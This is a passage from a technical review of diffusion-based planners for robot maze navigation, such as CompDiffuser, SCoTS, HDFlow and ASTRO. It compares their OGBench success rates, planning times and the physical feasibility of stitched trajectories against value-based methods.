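| Point, stitch | 74 / 13 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 29 | 100 / 100 / 68 |
| Ant, stitch | 94 / 67 / 21 | 97 / 66 / 20 | 96 / 86 / 65 |
| Humanoid, stitch | 96 / 31 / 12 | 92 / 70 / 5 | 91 / 72 / 67 |
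| Ant, explore (no giant) | 37 / 4 | 90 / 21 | 81 / 27 |

On the mazes split into regions, CompDiffuser succeeded every time. RvS, the imitation method, scored 17, 1 and 3 on the same mazes, and 97, 55 and 38 when trained with the better of two kinds of data augmentation. In AntSoccer, CompDiffuser joined recordings of walking to recordings of dribbling, and Luo and colleagues report that it beat all the baselines.

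These scores are not directly comparable with OGBench's, because Luo and colleagues gave the robots more time. The ant had 2,000 steps in the large and giant mazes instead of 1,000, and the humanoid had 8,000 in the giant maze instead of 4,000. When they reran the baselines with the new limits, HIQL's score with the ant in the giant maze rose from 2% to 21%, so the original limit probably caused some of HIQL's failures there. In the large ant maze, however, all the baseline scores match OGBench's exactly, so they may still reflect the shorter limit.

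Nothing in the procedure favours short routes. The user has to choose the number of segments. If there are too few, the segments don't meet, and if there are too many, the plan goes back and forth to use up the extra length. CompDiffuser tolerates some extra segments. For a point agent in the giant maze, it had a 50–56% success rate with 7 to 12 segments and no replanning, while GSC's rate fell from 21% to 0%. Both methods plan only positions, and a point agent is easy to steer, so CompDiffuser's advantage probably comes from joining the segments better.

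### How much comes from replanning and the controller?

CompDiffuser generates a new plan whenever the agent strays too far from the current one. SCoTS, Lee and Choi's method, also replans, but at fixed intervals. Both papers report scores with a single plan:

| Maze, stitch data | CompDiffuser, one plan | CompDiffuser, replanning | SCoTS, one plan | SCoTS, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant | 53 | 68 | 89 | 100 |
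| Ant, large | 76 | 86 | 92 | 93 |
| Ant, giant | 27 | 65 | 84 | 87 |

More than half of CompDiffuser's success with the ant in the giant maze depends on replanning. Some failures come from the controller. In one example, the plan is sound but the ant fails to make a right turn and gets stuck, and replanning from there gives it another chance. How far ahead the controller aims matters much less. Luo and colleagues tried six distances from 8 to 28 steps, and success stayed between 60% and 68%.

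Planning only the ant's position also improves success in the giant maze. The success rate there was 65% with position alone, 41% when the plan included joint angles, and 28% when it also included joint speeds. In the medium maze, adding joint angles and speeds made no difference. A position-only plan leaves the ant's pose to the controller, so two segments can join wherever their paths cross, even if the ant's pose differs between them.

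On one graphics processor, CompDiffuser takes 1.5 seconds to plan a path for the point agent in the medium maze, 3.4 seconds in the large maze and 5 seconds in the giant maze. Decision Diffuser takes 0.23 seconds for a plan of the same length. CompDiffuser can also denoise all segments at once instead of in turn, which cuts the time in the giant maze to 2.7 seconds. This hardly affects the point agent's success if it can replan, but the ant's success rate falls from 65% to 48%.

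### Building long trajectories before training

SCoTS leaves the planner as it is and gives it longer trajectories to learn from. It builds them out of the short recordings:

1. A network turns each state into a code of the kind that Graph-Assisted Stitching (GAS) uses, in which distances approximate numbers of steps.
2. A new trajectory starts as a random recorded segment, with a random direction in the space of codes.
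3. The algorithm finds the ten recorded segments that begin closest to the trajectory's current end.
4. It scores each one by its progress in the chosen direction plus twice its novelty. Novelty is the average distance from the segment's end to the nearest codes already visited.
5. A diffusion model generates a smooth stretch of 26 states from the current end to the end of the best segment, and the algorithm appends it.
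6. After the last of these joins, an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions.

For the large ant maze, SCoTS makes 40 joins per trajectory and builds 5,000 trajectories, each about 1,000 steps long. Lee and Choi then train Hierarchical Diffuser on the result. They also retrain HIQL on the new data, which shows how much the data contributes without a diffusion planner. These are again success rates for medium, large and giant mazes:

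| Body and data | Hierarchical Diffuser, recordings | Hierarchical Diffuser, SCoTS data | HIQL, recordings | HIQL, SCoTS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, stitch | 24 / 17 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 74 / 13 / 0 | 82 / 67 / 27 |
| Ant, stitch | 71 / 36 / 0 | 97 / 93 / 87 | 94 / 67 / 2 | 94 / 91 / 55 |
| Ant, explore (no giant) | 42 / 13 | 99 / 98 | 37 / 4 | 94 / 77 |

The new data accounts for most of the improvement. With HIQL's settings unchanged, it raises HIQL's score with the ant in the giant maze from 2% to 55%. SynthER, which generates single steps instead of long trajectories, does not give HIQL a similar gain.

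CRL benefits less, although long trajectories should help it a lot by connecting distant starts and goals. With the ant, it reaches only 65%, 19% and 2% in the three mazes, compared with 95%, 83% and 16% with OGBench's long navigate recordings. The generated trajectories head in random directions, so the time they take to reach a place is probably a poor guide to how long a direct route would take.

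It is harder to say how far SCoTS improves on CompDiffuser. Lee and Choi copied the CompDiffuser and GSC scores from Luo and colleagues, who used longer time limits, and the scores of the value-based methods from OGBench, which used shorter ones. The controllers also differ: CompDiffuser uses a simple inverse dynamics model, while SCoTS uses a GCIQL policy for the point and a CRL policy for the ant. The point is easy to control, so SCoTS's lead of 89% to 53% without replanning is probably due mostly to better plans. With the ant, some of the lead may come from a controller that walks better.

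All this takes about 30 hours on one GPU, including 18 hours to train the planner and half an hour to generate the trajectories.

### Waypoints first, movement second

Coarse waypoints make long plans easier to generate when the data contains long trajectories, but Hierarchical Diffuser's failures on the original recordings show that they don't replace those trajectories when they are missing. *HDFlow* (Gireesh, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of generator for each level of planning.

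HDFlow plans from camera images. A world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next, turns the images into codes. A diffusion model then generates a series of subgoals between the current code and the goal's code. A second network, trained to distinguish successful sequences from failed ones, steers the subgoals away from ones likely to fail. Since this steering can push a plan into codes that don't correspond to anything real, HDFlow pulls each plan back towards similar successful ones.

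HDFlow fills in the movement between subgoals with rectified flow, a generator that learns to move from its starting point to a finished sequence along nearly straight lines. It therefore needs fewer steps than diffusion: 20 here, compared with 100 for the diffusion model that generates the subgoals. An inverse dynamics model turns the sequence into actions, and the upper level replans as the robot moves.

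| Mazes with images, medium / large / giant | Diffuser | Hierarchical Diffuser | Diffusion Veteran | HDFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 15 / 8 / 2 | 42 / 31 / 19 | 60 / 51 / 35 | 72 / 65 / 48 |
| Humanoid | 5 / 2 / 0 | 24 / 16 / 7 | 38 / 29 / 16 | 51 / 42 / 25 |

HDFlow beats the other diffusion planners in every maze. However, the comparison does not test stitching, because Gireesh and colleagues use OGBench's long navigate recordings as the successful examples and its stitch and explore data as the failures.

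With the ant, HDFlow does no better than CRL, which scored 94%, 84% and 47% in 2024 from images and navigate data alone. With the humanoid, no 2024 method exceeded 1%. One likely reason for HDFlow's success with the humanoid is that its world model keeps a running memory of earlier images, which can reveal how fast the limbs are moving. The world model also has an encoder for the robot's joint readings. If HDFlow used this encoder for the humanoid, the comparison with methods that see only images would be unfair.

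Gireesh and colleagues measured HDFlow's planning time on a furniture-assembly task, not in a maze. HDFlow, which uses diffusion at the upper level and flow at the lower, took 88 milliseconds per step and succeeded 68% of the time. A version with diffusion at both levels took 142 milliseconds and succeeded 43% of the time. A version with flow at both levels took 53 milliseconds but succeeded only 24% of the time, so the upper level seems to need diffusion.

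Hao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *CHD*, object to planning subgoals and movement separately. They attribute failures on long tasks to loose coupling between the two, and generate both in one diffusion process so that a subgoal can still change if the movement towards it looks bad.

### When a join is physically impossible

A generated join can look smooth but be impossible to follow. Luo and colleagues show a CompDiffuser plan that passes through a wall. The segments on either side covered little distance, so the one between them had to cover more than any recorded run.

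The harm from a bad join depends on where it appears. If it is in a plan, the agent gets stuck and can try another plan. If it is in generated training data, it looks like a recorded step through the wall, and a TD method can propagate value through it, much as a graph search uses a false link.

DiffStitch (2024), an early method for generating such data, was vulnerable to this problem. As *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, DiffStitch imitates the recorded behaviour to predict where a trajectory might go next, then looks for another trajectory close to that point in straight-line distance. A diffusion model fills in the states between them, and an inverse dynamics model predicts the actions. The target may lie behind a wall, the states in between may be impossible, and the predicted actions may not produce them.

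ASTRO addresses each of these faults:

1. It chooses a target by learned distance in steps instead of straight-line distance, and discards chains of segments whose learned distances don't match their step counts.
2. It generates actions first. A separate dynamics model, also a diffusion model, then predicts the states that these actions lead to.
3. It feeds the gap between the predicted states and the desired ones back into the next round of noise removal.
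4. It adds the actions to the dataset with the predicted states, so a join that misses its target can still be a realistic movement.

Yu and colleagues used the simulator to check the joins in the large ant maze. For each generated step, they tried random actions from the first state and counted a violation if none led close to the second. Violations occurred in 17.4% of steps when they planned the states first and inferred the actions afterwards, and in 5.3% with ASTRO. Both figures may be too high, because a random sample of the ant's eight-dimensional actions can easily miss one that works, but the same check applied to both methods. Even at the 5.3% rate, a ten-step join would be free of violations 58% of the time if violations were independent, compared with 15% at the higher rate.

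Fewer violations went with better policies. The table gives success rates for FQL, a TD method, after training on OGBench's stitch data with different additions:

| Maze | Nothing added | DiffStitch | States first, actions inferred | ASTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large | 29.2 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 57.3 |
| Ant, giant | 5.3 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| Humanoid, medium | 17.5 | 22.6 | 11.5 | 30.0 |

For the humanoid, planning the states first made FQL worse than adding no generated data, which suggests that bad joins can hurt performance. But feasible joins were not enough for the giant maze. ASTRO's generated ant trajectories last 180 steps, slightly less than the recorded runs, so value still has to propagate through many of them. SCoTS builds trajectories five times as long. The two methods' scores are not comparable because Yu and colleagues used versions of the tasks that reward reaching one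 fixed goal.

SCoTS relies on its smoothing step to keep joins realistic. Lee and Choi compared its joins with the simulator and found much smaller errors after smoothing, but they don't report how success changes without that step. Like GAS, SCoTS cannot represent one-way movement, a limitation Lee and Choi acknowledge.

Other researchers check plans at test time. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) leaves the planner unchanged and adds a learned module that helps select among its candidate plans. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) work with planners that predict the results of given actions. They infer an action from each predicted step and penalise the plan if the inferred action differs from the original. A prediction that drifts from what the robot can do should fail this check even if it ends at the goal.

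### Against value-based methods

The next table compares the two planners with other methods on stitch data in the giant mazes. TTGS adds graph search to HIQL's policies, and ReQRL learns a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

| Giant maze, stitch | CompDiffuser | SCoTS | GAS | HIQL with TTGS | ReQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 68 | 100 | at most 5 | 81 | 81 |
| Ant | 65 | 87 | 88 | 79 | 67 |
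| Humanoid | 67 | not tested | 82 | 78 | 79 |

Diffusion planners far outperform the value-based methods of 2024, but not the best later ones. SCoTS scores highest with the point robot and matches GAS with the ant. CompDiffuser has the lowest scores with both robots despite its longer time limits, and it takes several seconds to plan.

SCoTS is also partly value-based, because it learns its distances by TD updates and uses value-based policies to carry out its plans. It links neighbouring recordings much as GAS does, but before training instead of during the search for a route.

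CompDiffuser learns no values. Its planner imitates short stretches of recordings, and its controller imitates recorded actions. Goal-conditioned imitation trained on the same data scores 0 in all three giant mazes, so CompDiffuser's success shows that TD learning is not the only way to stitch over long distances. Requiring neighbouring segments to agree can also make this possible, at least when the planner needs to consider only the agent's position.
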